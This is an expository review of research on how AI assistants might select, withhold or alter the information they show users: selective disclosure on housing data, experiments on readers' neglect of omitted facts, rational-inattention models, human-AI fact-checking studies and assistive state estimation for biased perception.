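Guo and Spiess tried several rules on data from the American Housing Survey for 1,521 owner-occupied homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The data include 44 characteristics of each home, such as its size, building type, heating, neighbourhood ratings and the owner's estimate of its market value. The assistant may show any of them except that estimate.

A formula, not a person, read these descriptions. It starts with the averages and correlations in the sample, treats the 44 characteristics as jointly normal, and updates naively on whatever it receives. Half of its loss comes from its error about the price, and half from its errors about everything else, with more weight on the characteristics that help to predict price. The loss is scaled to equal 1 when the formula is shown nothing.

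| Characteristics shown | Fixed list | Furthest from average | Greedy, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The fixed list in the table already allows for overlap between characteristics. It starts with the size of the home, then adds the building type and whether the owner owns the lot. With ten characteristics, the greedy algorithm (here without its stopping rule) has less than half the loss of this list. For up to three characteristics, Guo and Spiess could also try every possible set for each home, which lowered the loss with three from 0.249 to 0.228.

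The greedy algorithm's ten characteristics also give a lower loss than all 43. When only the stopping rule limits it, the algorithm shows a median of 25 characteristics per home, and the loss falls further, to 0.13. Guo and Spiess say this is because minor, weakly correlated characteristics add noise to the reader's estimate of the price. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because extra facts would improve the estimate on average if the reader's model of homes were accurate.

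A larger reason is probably that the assistant knows each home's market value and picks facts that move the reader's guess towards it. Suppose a home is worth more than its 43 characteristics suggest, perhaps because of the view. The assistant can show the generous floor area and leave out the poor heating, and the reader will correctly guess a high price. The ten facts then convey something about the price that the full list does not, which would be impossible if the assistant didn't know the price. Guo and Spiess's general definition of this kind of loss instead measures error against the price that the other characteristics predict. By that measure, this reader would make no error when shown all 43, so no selection could do better.

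Using the price also gives the greedy algorithm an advantage over the fixed list. The only case-by-case rule in the trial that doesn't use the price shows the characteristics furthest from their averages, and it did worse than the fixed list at every size reported. But that rule also ignores correlations and how much each characteristic counts, so we can't tell from the trial how much choosing case by case would help an assistant that doesn't know the answer in advance.

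Guo and Spiess also simulated a sophisticated reader for up to three characteristics. It learned what each choice implies from 100,000 artificial homes generated by the normal model. On a fresh set of artificial homes, it did better than the naive reader, with a loss of 0.23 at three characteristics compared with the naive reader's 0.27. On the real homes, it did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.26 compared with 0.25. Guo and Spiess attribute this to differences between the artificial and real homes. A reader who draws conclusions from what the assistant chose needs to understand both the assistant's rule and the world accurately, and if she is wrong about the world, those conclusions can leave her worse off than a naive reader.

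### Users with other beliefs, knowledge or goals

In the model, the user and assistant start with the same accurate probabilities. Suppose instead that the user has lived in damp flats all her life and expects damp in 60% of them, when the true figure is 5%. In a dry flat, her error about damp is 0.6² = 0.36, which is more than her error of 0.25 about the balcony, so it is most useful to tell her there is no damp. An assistant that goes by its own statistics will treat a dry flat as unremarkable and tell her about the balcony. Her expected error is then about 0.35, compared with about 0.25 if the assistant measures surprise against her expectations. Guo and Spiess's formulas work equally well with the user's own probabilities, but the assistant has to find out what those are, a problem the paper leaves to later work.

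She may instead fill the gaps with the most typical case that fits what she has seen and treat it as fact, as Guo and Spiess describe. If 40% of flats have a balcony, she assumes this one has none unless told otherwise. When features are yes/no and independent, her error on each one she isn't told about is 0 if this stereotype is right and 1 if it is wrong. The assistant should then use all its space for exceptions to the stereotype, and mentioning a common exception helps her as much as mentioning a rare one.

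A user's private knowledge is less of a problem if she is sophisticated. She might have visited the flat or seen photographs that the assistant doesn't know about. Guo and Spiess prove that such knowledge can only reduce a sophisticated user's expected squared error under any given rule. So the rule that is best for a user who knows nothing else also gives the best guarantee when the assistant can't tell what she knows, although it may use a line on something she has already seen.

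They note that the proof breaks down for a naive reader, as the example of flats with a balcony, a garden or neither shows. With room for one fact, the greedy algorithm shows nothing when a flat has neither, and the naive reader's expected error over all flats is 2/27, or about 0.074. If she has already walked past each building and seen whether there is a balcony, her expected error rises to 1/12, or about 0.083. When a flat has neither feature, she knows there is no balcony, reads nothing into the assistant's silence, and puts the chance of a garden at one half. The assistant was silent to keep her from drawing this conclusion, but she drew it from what she had seen. A sophisticated reader would have understood from the silence that the flat has neither.

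Guo and Spiess also leave to future work the case where the assistant and the user have different goals. They suggest that highlighting may still work when trust is incomplete, since the assistant can only choose which true facts to show. Economists have run experiments on this kind of communication, and the results are also evidence about which type of reader people resemble.

### Which kind of reader people resemble

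Research on choosing which information to show people often uses simulated people. *Dynamic Information Sub-Selection for Decision Support* (2024), for example, tests its method on a synthetic decision-maker that becomes less certain of its predictions when overloaded. Experiments with real readers come mostly from economics.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that fell on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

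In one round, the first number was 150, and those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. A sophisticated reader knows that the two missing numbers are below 100, counts each as 70, and gets 110. A naive reader in Guo and Spiess's sense counts each as 100, the average of all possible draws, and gets 120. Someone who forgets the missing numbers and averages the four on the screen gets 130. The participants' mean answer was 119.4. A control group saw the same numbers plus a "70" in place of each missing one, and their mean answer was 109.8.

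The mean of 119.4 combines two kinds of people. Just over half the participants followed a recognisable pattern across rounds, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. To find out what those who ignored them were doing, Enke ran a version in which the computer picked the visible numbers at random. The naive reader in the model would still count each missing number as 100, but a considerable share of participants again averaged only the visible numbers. Their approach is cruder than the naive reader's because they do not use general knowledge to fill the gaps.

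This difference can change which fact the assistant should show. Suppose the six numbers are 90, 90, 110, 110, 110 and 150, with a true average of 110, and the assistant may show only one. For the model's naive reader, the best choice is 150, the most unusual number, because she counts the other five as 100 each and estimates 108. A person who averages what she sees would answer 150 if shown that number, but would correctly answer 110 if shown 110. Similarly, an assistant that lists only what is unusual about a flat could make such a user think the whole flat is unusual.

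People take more account of what was left out when something draws their attention to it. In Enke's experiment, a one-line hint to think about the numbers not shown roughly halved people's neglect of them, but six practice rounds with feedback made no difference. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to add up, even though the missing ones were just as easy to infer. This suggests that users who are already short of attention may be more likely to overlook what an assistant leaves out.

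Readers also remain too trusting when the sender has its own interests. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) paired readers with senders who wanted them to guess as high as possible. The sender could show at most one or at most three pieces of evidence from a pool of up to fifty. Readers discounted what they saw more heavily as the pool grew, so they understood that the sender was selecting, but their guesses were still too high in all six versions of the experiment. Both sides knew the size of the pool, and Farina and colleagues point out that readers outside the laboratory often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) likewise found that many readers are not sceptical enough about what a sender withholds unless they get repeated feedback.

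Codes like the one for parking and roof repairs are even harder for a reader, since she has to infer one feature from the decision to show another. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose one or both of two attributes. The senders expected readers who saw only one attribute to become more suspicious about the other, but readers did not, because they missed the connection between the two choices.

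These experiments are a good reason to avoid rules that only a sophisticated reader can interpret. They also suggest that the model's description of a naive reader is too optimistic for some users, who need to be reminded of what is missing. The control group in Enke's experiment did well because the screen gave a rough value for everything it left out. An assistant with room for a few lines can't do that for each of forty features, but it could use one line to tell the user that the rest are typical for the area. None of these studies tested such a line, and it would take the place of one of the k facts.

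## Leaving information out so that the user attends to the rest

In the housing trial, the reader could receive only a fixed number of facts. More often, a user can read everything. A traveller comparing two trains can open every page her booking assistant offers, but each page takes effort, so she decides what to read and when to stop. Adding or removing a page can change how she treats the others.

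### A price on attention

Economists call a user *rationally inattentive* if she weighs the effort of learning something against what it is worth to her. The idea goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 1998. The usual measure of her effort is the fall in her uncertainty, counted in bits. One bit is what she learns from a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the answer she ends up with is right only with probability q, she has learned

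1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits,

or 0.53 bits when q is 0.9 and 0.28 bits when q is 0.8.

Suppose a user is choosing between two equally likely answers. A right answer is worth 1 to her, and the effort of taking in each bit of information subtracts 0.5. Becoming certain gains her 0.5 over a blind guess but takes 0.5 in effort, so she ends up no better off than if she had guessed. She does best to stop when her probability of being right, q, reaches 0.8, which gains 0.3 and takes 0.14 in effort. If each bit subtracts 1 instead, she does best to stop at two-thirds. She never becomes completely certain, because the effort needed for each further gain in accuracy rises without limit as q approaches 1.

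Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, contrast this effort per bit with a fixed budget of bits that takes no effort to use up. If the user has such a budget and wants the same outcome as the assistant, full disclosure is always best, because she will use the budget on whatever the assistant would have picked for her. The housing assistant had to choose what to show only because its reader could not pick out the most useful information unaided. If each bit takes effort, the user may instead stop sooner than the assistant would like.

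### One issue or several

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study an assistant that wants the user to decide well but gives no weight to her effort, as a teacher might care only about a student's results. They prove that full information is best in every decision problem when there is a single issue, meaning two possible states, but that with more states, withholding some information leads to better decisions in some problems, though not all.

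If the only question is whether a train is running, the user chooses only how sure to become. She can skim the assistant's answer, so a full answer can't make her spend more effort on becoming certain than it's worth. Hiding part of the answer can only leave her less sure.

Suppose there is a second issue she could read about instead. Two trains leave at the same time. One is usually punctual, which is worth 10 to her, and one has a quiet carriage, which is worth 6. Each train is equally likely to be the punctual one and, independently, equally likely to be the quiet one. A seat map shows which train is quiet and takes an effort of 0.5 to check. A long table of past arrivals shows which is punctual and takes an effort of 4.

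| What she reads | Average reward from the journey | Effort | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Seat map | 11 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Arrivals table | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Both | 13 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

When the assistant offers both the seat map and the arrivals table, the user checks the seat map and stops, because the table would then add only 2 to her reward for an effort of 4. If the assistant leaves out the seat map, the table adds 5, so she reads it, and her average reward from the journey rises from 11 to 13. She loses nothing by not seeing the seat map, because she would take the punctual train whichever train was quiet.

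This works because she could base the same choice on either document. If the second document were a lunch menu, hiding it would not make the arrivals table more useful to read, unless reading the menu would have tired her.

If an assistant can reduce the arrivals table to one line, "the 9:05 is usually on time", it doesn't need to hide anything, because the user will read the line and take the punctual train. This solution isn't possible in the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, where effort depends on how much the user learns about the state, however briefly it is worded. That assumption fits material she has to digest for herself, such as evidence she wants to check, better than a summary she is willing to trust.

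### From downplaying to exaggerating

The 2020 paper established when withholding can help. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) works out what to withhold in a model with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student may answer with any number a between −1 and 1, and she loses (a − θ)² when the right answer is θ. Her effort is κ‖v − μ‖², where μ is her belief before the lesson, v is her belief after it, and κ sets how much effort a given change in belief takes. The teacher cares only about the student's exam result, not her effort.

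The student bothers to tell two labels apart only if

|a − a′| ≥ √κ · ‖v − v′‖,

where a and a′ are the answers she would give after each label, and v and v′ are the beliefs each would leave her with. If the teacher labels every question correctly, "true" and "uncertain" lead to answers that differ by 1 and beliefs that lie √2 apart. The student therefore separates them only while κ is at most 1/2. Above that, she learns just enough to rule out one extreme on each question, and answers 2/3 or −2/3.

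When the three answers are equally likely, the best labelling rule changes at κ = 0.5, 0.86, 1.5 and 2. The table gives one case from each range.

| κ | Best rule for the teacher | Average squared error | Error with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Label every question correctly | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Label 21% of the true and false questions "uncertain" | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | Label every uncertain question "true" | 0.17 | 0.22 |
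| 1.8 | Label 79% of the uncertain questions "true" and the rest "false" | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | No rule helps | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At κ = 0.8 the teacher downplays by labelling some true and false questions "uncertain". The student's belief after seeing that label is then closer to her beliefs after seeing the other labels, but her answers still differ by 1, so telling the labels apart is worth the effort again. She makes mistakes only on the mislabelled questions, and these mistakes are large but rare.

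As attention takes more effort, the teacher would have to mislabel more and more questions to keep the student interested. Once the effort reaches 0.86, the teacher does better to drop the "uncertain" label and exaggerate. The student then answers −1 to "false" and 0.5 to "true", so she is often wrong but never by more than a half. The exaggeration is meant to keep her attention, whereas a tilt indicator that overstates the angle for a pilot who underestimates it is correcting a misreading.

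These rules depend on the student knowing them. A naive student thinks every label is correct, so the teacher's mislabelling gives her no new reason to pay attention. Even if she paid full attention, she would answer 1 to every question labelled "true" at κ = 1. Her average error would be 0.33, which is worse than with correct labels. Many people in Enke's experiment took a selection at face value even after learning the rule behind it, so the three-state result is a poor guide for an assistant with ordinary users.

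### Details or just a recommendation

Bloedel and Segal study a user who chooses between acting and not acting, such as whether to make an investment that will gain or lose some amount. Taking in the assistant's message requires effort in proportion to the number of bits she absorbs. As in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the assistant ignores this effort, and full disclosure is always best when there are only two states.

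Suppose the investment will gain or lose $2,000, $6,000 or $18,000, with all six outcomes equally likely, and each bit costs her the equivalent of $2,000. In a symmetric case like this, a rationally inattentive user chooses wrongly with probability

1 / (1 + 2^(x/c)),

where x is the average amount at stake given the message and c is the price of a bit. Told the exact amounts, she is wrong one time in three when $2,000 is at stake, one time in nine for $6,000 and one time in 513 for $18,000.

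| What the assistant's message gives | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|
| The exact gain or loss | $456 |
| Only "invest" or "don't invest" | $410 |
| The exact figure for $2,000, otherwise only "invest" or "don't invest" | $345 |

Under the last rule, a bare "invest" means $12,000 is at stake on average, and she gets it wrong only one time in 65. She becomes slightly less careful with the $18,000 investments and much more careful with the $6,000 ones. She also takes in more information overall. If the assistant uses the same message for the $2,000 investments, the average stakes fall to about $8,700 and she gets one decision in 21 wrong, whatever its size. She makes fewer mistakes on the $2,000 investments, but she loses more from her extra mistakes on the larger ones than she saves.

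The general result follows the same pattern. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), Bloedel and Segal find that the assistant should fully reveal low-stakes states and pool those with intermediate and high stakes. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel describes this as giving a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and letting the user study the details otherwise. Bloedel and Segal also find that the assistant should usually give more detail when attention costs the user more. In the example, if each bit costs $4,000, the assistant does best to give the exact figure every time.

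An assistant that cares about the user's decision but not the effort of making it also has an incentive to overstate the stakes to get her attention. Unless it is committed in advance to a rule for what it tells her, she will learn to discount what it says. Bloedel and Segal show that without such a commitment, the assistant can convey at most whether to act, even though it and the user agree on the right action.

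### Should the assistant ignore her effort?

In both models, the assistant has no reason to hide information if it counts the user's effort the same way she does. Ignoring extra information takes no effort in these models, so Good's theorem still holds for reward minus effort, and full disclosure always maximizes this net reward for her.

In the train example, leaving out the seat map raises the journey's reward by 2 but the user's effort by 3.5, so her reward minus effort falls from 10.5 to 9. Hiding the map is right only if the assistant counts a unit of her effort as less than about 0.57 units of reward.

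In an assistance game, the shared reward includes everything the user cares about, such as not having to read a long table. So these results don't give an assistant that shares her goals a reason to withhold information. They apply when someone else has a stake in the decision, as patients do when the user is their doctor, or when the user would later wish she had tried harder. An assistant can easily mistake an ordinary wish to save time for a lack of effort that she would later regret.

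A better reason to show less is that ignoring things also takes effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) includes this effort in a model of shopping with an AI assistant. The user describes what she wants, and the assistant replies with a list of n products. A more precise description takes her more effort, and looking through the list takes further effort proportional to log n. Even though the assistant gives full weight to both kinds of effort, a shorter list can be better, because skipping part of it takes effort, whereas Lipnowski's traveller can skip a page with none.

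The best length for the list depends on how many features the user has left unspecified. If she has not mentioned price or style, and each comes in three kinds, the assistant needs to show nine pairs of headphones to cover every combination. If she names a price range, it needs to show three. In the model, the list grows exponentially with the number of features. In Dong and colleagues' example with 15 features, the best list has 15 products, although the growth rate they quote for it, exp(0.15 · 15), is about 9.5.

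They also find that the shopper's best strategy depends on how the assistant draws up the list. If it samples products according to its beliefs about her taste, then over a range of effort levels she should describe some of what she wants and choose from several options. If it can also lean its sample towards what she told it, and there are many features, she should rely entirely on describing or entirely on browsing, whichever takes less effort. All of this is theory. If effort grows with the logarithm of the number of products, going from 50 products to 100 is no more tiring than going from one to two, which is hard to believe of a real shopper.

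### What people do with an AI's prediction

A prediction from an AI system could also lead people to make less effort to find evidence of their own, so a vaguer prediction might keep them working and lead to better decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first round, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. They could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

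Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it gave a probability of 1 than when it gave one half. To test whether vaguer predictions would therefore help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. If effort fell steeply enough as predictions became more confident, this curve would bend downwards over some range, and blurring the predictions in that range would raise average accuracy. The estimated curve bent upwards, as the driver's payoff did in the bridge example, so showing the exact prediction was best.

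The second round tested that conclusion on 2,000 other people. Each person judged eight statements under each of five rules, and under three of those rules the person made every decision.

| What participants saw | Correct | Seconds per statement | Used outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48.3 | 69% |
| One of three probabilities (low, middle, high) | 72.5% | 44.6 | 63% |
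| The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 | 63% |

Seeing the prediction made people a little less thorough, but the benefit far outweighed that harm. This is good evidence against hiding the prediction altogether. It is little help in deciding whether to simplify the prediction, because the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and too much to their own evidence (0.8 and 1.6, where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence). Correcting the underweighting would have raised accuracy by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, and correcting the overweighting by 1.7. The drop in effort made participants' own evidence only slightly worse overall, but on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, it lowered the share they would have judged correctly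 unaided by 2.7 percentage points.

In an August 2026 update, the same researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger system. With web search, it judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. If people responded to its predictions as they had to GPT-4o's, they would get 83.0% right, so overconfidence in their own evidence would reduce their accuracy more than it did with GPT-4o. The update involved no new participants, and people might well defer more to a better system.

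The experiment tested a single issue, whether a statement is true, so it can't show whether removing one issue would help users attend to another. It shows that the tendency to be lazy was weak in one task, but it may be stronger in others. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people put in nearly 40% less effort when given more precise predictions and were more accurate with less precise ones.

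Other studies attribute problems with full disclosure more to reasoning than to effort. In *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) report an experiment with loan underwriters in which coarser predictions could improve decisions if the designer set the thresholds well. They attribute the harm from detailed predictions to mistakes with probabilities. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate on average when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when they had the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Hiding the predictions would not have helped them on average either.

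### Adjusting the amount to the moment

How much information a user can handle also changes as she gets tired or stressed. In *Balancing the Mental Load*, Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel built an agent that estimates this limit from her mistakes. In their 2026 study, 120 people played a bomb-defusing game in which the agent named between three and ten wires to remember, then tested the player on them. After each answer, it updated its estimate of how many wires the player could currently remember. The researchers set the penalty for naming too many wires at five times the penalty for naming too few, and built in the assumption that players would improve with practice and get worse under stress and fatigue.

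Players made fewer errors with this agent than with a simpler one. Both agents named about the same number of wires on average, so the improvement came from when this agent named more wires and when it named fewer. A version tuned on data from earlier players did no better than the version based on published memory research.

The simpler agent was a weak baseline. It added a wire after every correct answer and removed one only after two failures in a row. Over a long game, players under that rule end up failing about seven times in ten. The wires were also all equally useful, so the agent only had to decide how many to name. A real assistant that shows less to a tired user also has to decide which facts she can do without.

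## Correcting biased perception by changing what is shown

An assistant can show a user the right facts, in an amount she can handle, and still fail because she misreads them. But if it knew that the driver at the junction read the bridge sign backwards, it could swap the words on the sign so that she would reach the correct conclusion about the bridge.

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) developed this idea into a general method called *assistive state estimation*. They had in mind users such as people steering robots over a slow connection or walking through a building with little sight. The assistant can't change how these users form beliefs, so it changes the observations they base them on.

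### Finding the display that leaves her with the right belief

At each moment, the method goes through the same steps:

1. The assistant receives its own observation and updates its belief b about the state.
2. For each display o that it could show, it predicts the belief b̂ₒ that the user would hold after seeing it.
3. It shows the display whose predicted belief is closest to its own.
4. She acts on what she has seen, the state changes, and the assistant starts again.

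If Ω is the set of possible displays, the assistant shows

õ = arg min D(b ‖ b̂ₒ), taken over all o in Ω.

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(b ‖ b̂ₒ) = Σₛ b(s) log₂ ( b(s) / b̂ₒ(s) ).

It is 0 when the two beliefs are identical, and it grows as she gives less probability to states that the assistant considers likely. If the assistant is certain of the state, the formula reduces to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability she gives to that state.

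Suppose the phone guide's user could be standing in any of eight spots, and the camera shows the app exactly which one. From her spot, the app can name a door, which is visible from all eight spots, a chair, visible from two, or a piano, visible from one. Naming the door leaves a divergence of 3 bits, the chair 1 and the piano 0, so the app should name the piano. But if she has never learned where the piano stands, naming it won't help her work out where she is. It then leaves 3 bits too, and the app should name the chair.

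The measure also penalises false confidence. Suppose the app is 70% sure that she is in the kitchen and 30% sure that she is in the hall. A description that leaves her thinking the two are equally likely has a divergence of 0.12 bits, while one that makes her 99% sure of the kitchen has a divergence of 1.12 bits. For continuous quantities, such as an angle or the position of a car, Reddy and colleagues give every belief the same fixed spread, so the assistant only has to bring her best estimate as close as possible to its own.

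This objective doesn't include her goal, so it suits an assistant that doesn't know what she is trying to do. Reddy and colleagues contrast their method with one by Bühler and Weisswange, also from 2020, which picks messages that lead the user to the best action and so needs her reward function. The drawback of leaving out her goal is that, in the room with the pillar, the assistant would name the piano and not the table. The assistant also looks only one step ahead, so it won't choose a slightly worse display now to prepare her for the next one.

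### Learning how she misreads

The predictions in step 2 come from a user model, and the assistant can't observe beliefs directly. Reddy and colleagues infer them from her past actions. After each attempt at a task, the assistant asks her what she was trying to do and computes a near-optimal policy π for that task. It then looks back at what she saw and did, and searches for the way of perceiving that would best explain her actions. If φ describes a way of perceiving, the probability of an action a after an observation o is

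p(a | o, φ) = Σₛ π(a | s) b_φ(s | o),

where b_φ(s | o) is the probability she would give to state s if she perceived in that way. The assistant chooses the φ that maximises the sum of log p(a | o, φ) over all her recorded actions. In the full method, these beliefs also depend on what she saw and did earlier.

Suppose a pilot must keep a spacecraft level, and the near-optimal policy fires a thruster with probability 0.9 when the tilt is at least 8 degrees and 0.2 when it is smaller. Her dial showed 10 degrees on ten occasions, and she fired on three of them. If she perceives the full tilt, the probability of those choices is 0.9³ · 0.1⁷. If she perceives half of it, she believed the tilt was 5 degrees each time, and the probability is 0.2³ · 0.8⁷, about 23,000 times higher, so the assistant concludes that she perceives half the tilt.

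This reasoning attributes every departure from the near-optimal policy to misperception. But a pilot who sees the tilt correctly and is slow to press the key, or who wants to save fuel, would leave the same record as one who misperceives the tilt. The assistant therefore has to ask about the pilot's task before it can tell a false belief from a different goal. It needs this information only to fit the model, and can then help her with tasks it knows nothing about.

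The amount of data needed depends on how much the designer assumes in advance. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues trained a neural network to model an unfamiliar way of reading digits, which took thousands of episodes. For real pilots, they fitted a two-parameter curve to about fifteen ten-second flights per pilot. Such a curve can capture how strongly a pilot underestimates tilt, but it would not capture a tendency to misread the dial only when busy with something else.

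### Ten degrees shown as twenty

Suppose the pilot perceives half of any tilt shown on the dial. When the true tilt is 10 degrees, an accurate dial makes her think it is 5. The assistant finds the reading she would perceive as 10 degrees, which is 20, and sets the dial to that. The table shows how this affects other pilots at the same true tilt.

| Pilot | Belief if the dial shows 10° | Belief if the dial shows 20° |
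|---|---|---|
| Perceives half the tilt | 5° | 10° |
| Perceives the tilt correctly | 10° | 20° |
| Perceives half, but has learned to double what she perceives | 10° | 20° |
| Perceives half, and halves it again because she knows the dial doubles | – | 5° |

A pilot without the bias is now wrong by 10 degrees, twice the error that the biased pilot made with an accurate dial. She might overcorrect and tip the craft the other way. This could happen when a colleague takes over, or when the original pilot loses the bias after a month of practice.

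The pilot in the last row knows that the dial doubles every tilt, so she halves her reading. This would be right for anyone who sees the dial correctly, but the assistant doubled the displayed tilt to offset her bias, so halving brings her back to the 5 degrees she would have believed without help. To avoid this, she would also need to know about her own bias.

Doubling can also be too strong for a pilot who does have the bias. If she perceives 80% of any tilt, she will think a 10-degree tilt is 8 degrees with an accurate dial and 16 with a doubled one. Doubling reduces the error only for pilots who perceive less than two-thirds of the tilt. An assistant that is unsure of the bias should therefore exaggerate less. If a pilot is equally likely to perceive half the tilt or all of it, a reading of 12 degrees gives the lowest expected squared error, 10, compared with 12.5 for an accurate dial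 and 50 for a doubled one.

Reddy and colleagues assume that users don't change how they perceive after the assistant starts altering displays. They say that when users do adapt, adapting tends to improve their performance. But their pilots flew with the altered dial for less than two minutes in total, which left little time to notice the exaggeration and correct for it.

### Four studies with the same twelve people

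Reddy and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with the same 12 participants (11 men and one woman, average age 25). For each task, the F value compares the variation explained by assistance with the unexplained variation. A larger F is stronger evidence that assistance made a difference, though the difference may be small.

| Task | Compared with | Result with assistance | Order of conditions |
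|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits revealed row by row | Rows in random order | 74.2% correct against 71.7% (F = 7.97) | Mixed at random |
| Driving with delayed video | The delayed video | Higher driving score (F = 41.01) | Balanced |
| Navigating with an incomplete mental map | Objects not chosen by the assistant | Reached the goal sooner (F = 18.02) | Assistance always last |
| Keeping a lunar lander level | An accurate tilt indicator | Less tilt (F = 6.30) | Assistance always last |

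In the digit task, participants saw a handwritten digit revealed one row of pixels at a time and guessed what it was after each of the 28 rows. The assistant saw the whole digit and chose the next row, usually one near the middle or one with a lot of ink. Participants recognised digits much earlier this way than when rows appeared from top to bottom, but that order is easy to beat because the top rows are mostly blank. The statistical test compares the assistant's choices with random rows, which are harder to beat, and Reddy and colleagues describe the effect as not substantial. The test also appears to count nearly every guess as a separate observation. Successive guesses at one digit will be similar, so the result is probably less certain than the test suggests.

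The driving game gives the strongest evidence. The video repeatedly ran for a quarter of a second, then froze for a quarter of a second. Participants could tell that it was delayed, but they steered as if it were current. The assistant received the same video and had no extra information. It used the last good frame and the participant's steering to predict where the car was, then drew the road from there. Each person drove three 50-second runs with this help and three without. With help, their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale (Reddy and colleagues, published version), so most were still far from confident. With simulated drivers, the method still helped at delays of up to a second, but the predictions and the driving got worse as the delay grew.

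In the navigation task, participants had to cross a five-by-five grid without seeing where they were. At each step, they read the name of one object in front of them and worked out their position from a map. The researchers deliberately left 26 of the 78 objects off that map. An assistant that assumed participants knew where every object was often named the missing ones, because each stood in only one place and would have been very informative to someone who knew its location. Participants rated this guidance no more helpful than objects the assistant hadn't chosen. Once the assistant's user model was fitted to reflect that participants ignored the missing objects, it named only objects that were both unique and on the map. The average helpfulness rating rose to 6.92 out of 7. One person's data was too noisy to fit the model, so the researchers had to pool data from several participants.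 They could do this because everyone's map was missing the same objects, whereas real users would not all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Only the lunar lander task involved a bias that participants brought with them. Pilots in this game tend to land at an unsafe angle, and Reddy and colleagues suspected that they underestimate small tilts. The assistant could rotate the tilt indicator but nothing else on the screen. The researchers also blended the body of the lander into the background so that participants could not easily compare it with the indicator. Based on the fitted models, the assistant exaggerated the tilt by a different amount for each person, and the lander stayed more level. Participants agreed more strongly that they could tell when it was tilted (6.33, up from 5.67), but their belief that they could straighten it in time hardly changed (4.58, up from 4.42).

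In the navigation and lander tasks, participants always used the assistant last, when they had the most practice, because it learned from the unassisted attempts. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance was roughly flat before the assistant was introduced and then improved sharply, which does not look like gradual learning. That is a fair point, but a group that continued without assistance would have shown whether practice alone produced the same improvement. The lander result is also the least secure of the four because only 12 people took part.

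None of these studies measured what participants believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could have come from something other than more accurate beliefs. A bigger movement on the dial could make a pilot react sooner even if she had always judged the tilt correctly. Beliefs could be observed only in simulations. In a scanned model of a house, a simulated user who heard about one object at a time reached every goal with assistance, compared with 73% of them without. Assistance also raised the probability she gave to her true position from about 0.18 to 0.49 (geometric means). But the assistant knew exactly how this user formed her beliefs, which it never would with a person.

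### Better models of the user

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have developed the model of the user more than the altered display. *IG-MCTS* (2025) gets closer to measuring beliefs. More than 50 people recruited online followed a robot through a maze and edited a map as it sent them images. Each edit recorded a change in what the person thought the maze looked like, so the researchers could learn how people update a map without inferring it from task success.

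*More Than Irrational* (2025) considers a user whose memory of earlier observations fades. The assistant uses her actions to estimate her memory limits and what she currently remembers, then reminds her of one thing she saw. The reminder is a true observation, so it corrects her belief without distorting anything.

The bias may be harder to identify than the tilt example suggests. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies whether an observer can detect a hidden perceptual bias from behaviour, and distinguishes two kinds of bias. In the first, the user distorts outcomes in the same way whatever she believes, like the pilot who halves every tilt. In the second, she plays down evidence that contradicts her beliefs, so no fixed correction will work, because the display she needs depends on what she believes at that moment. The observer in this model doesn't learn from the user's reports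 of how things went, because doing so could reinforce the bias it is supposed to detect.

Many assistants still have no model of misperception. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates what a person believes about her surroundings, but the experiment assumes she perceives everything perfectly. According to the paper, how to model a person's perception and comprehension is an active research question.

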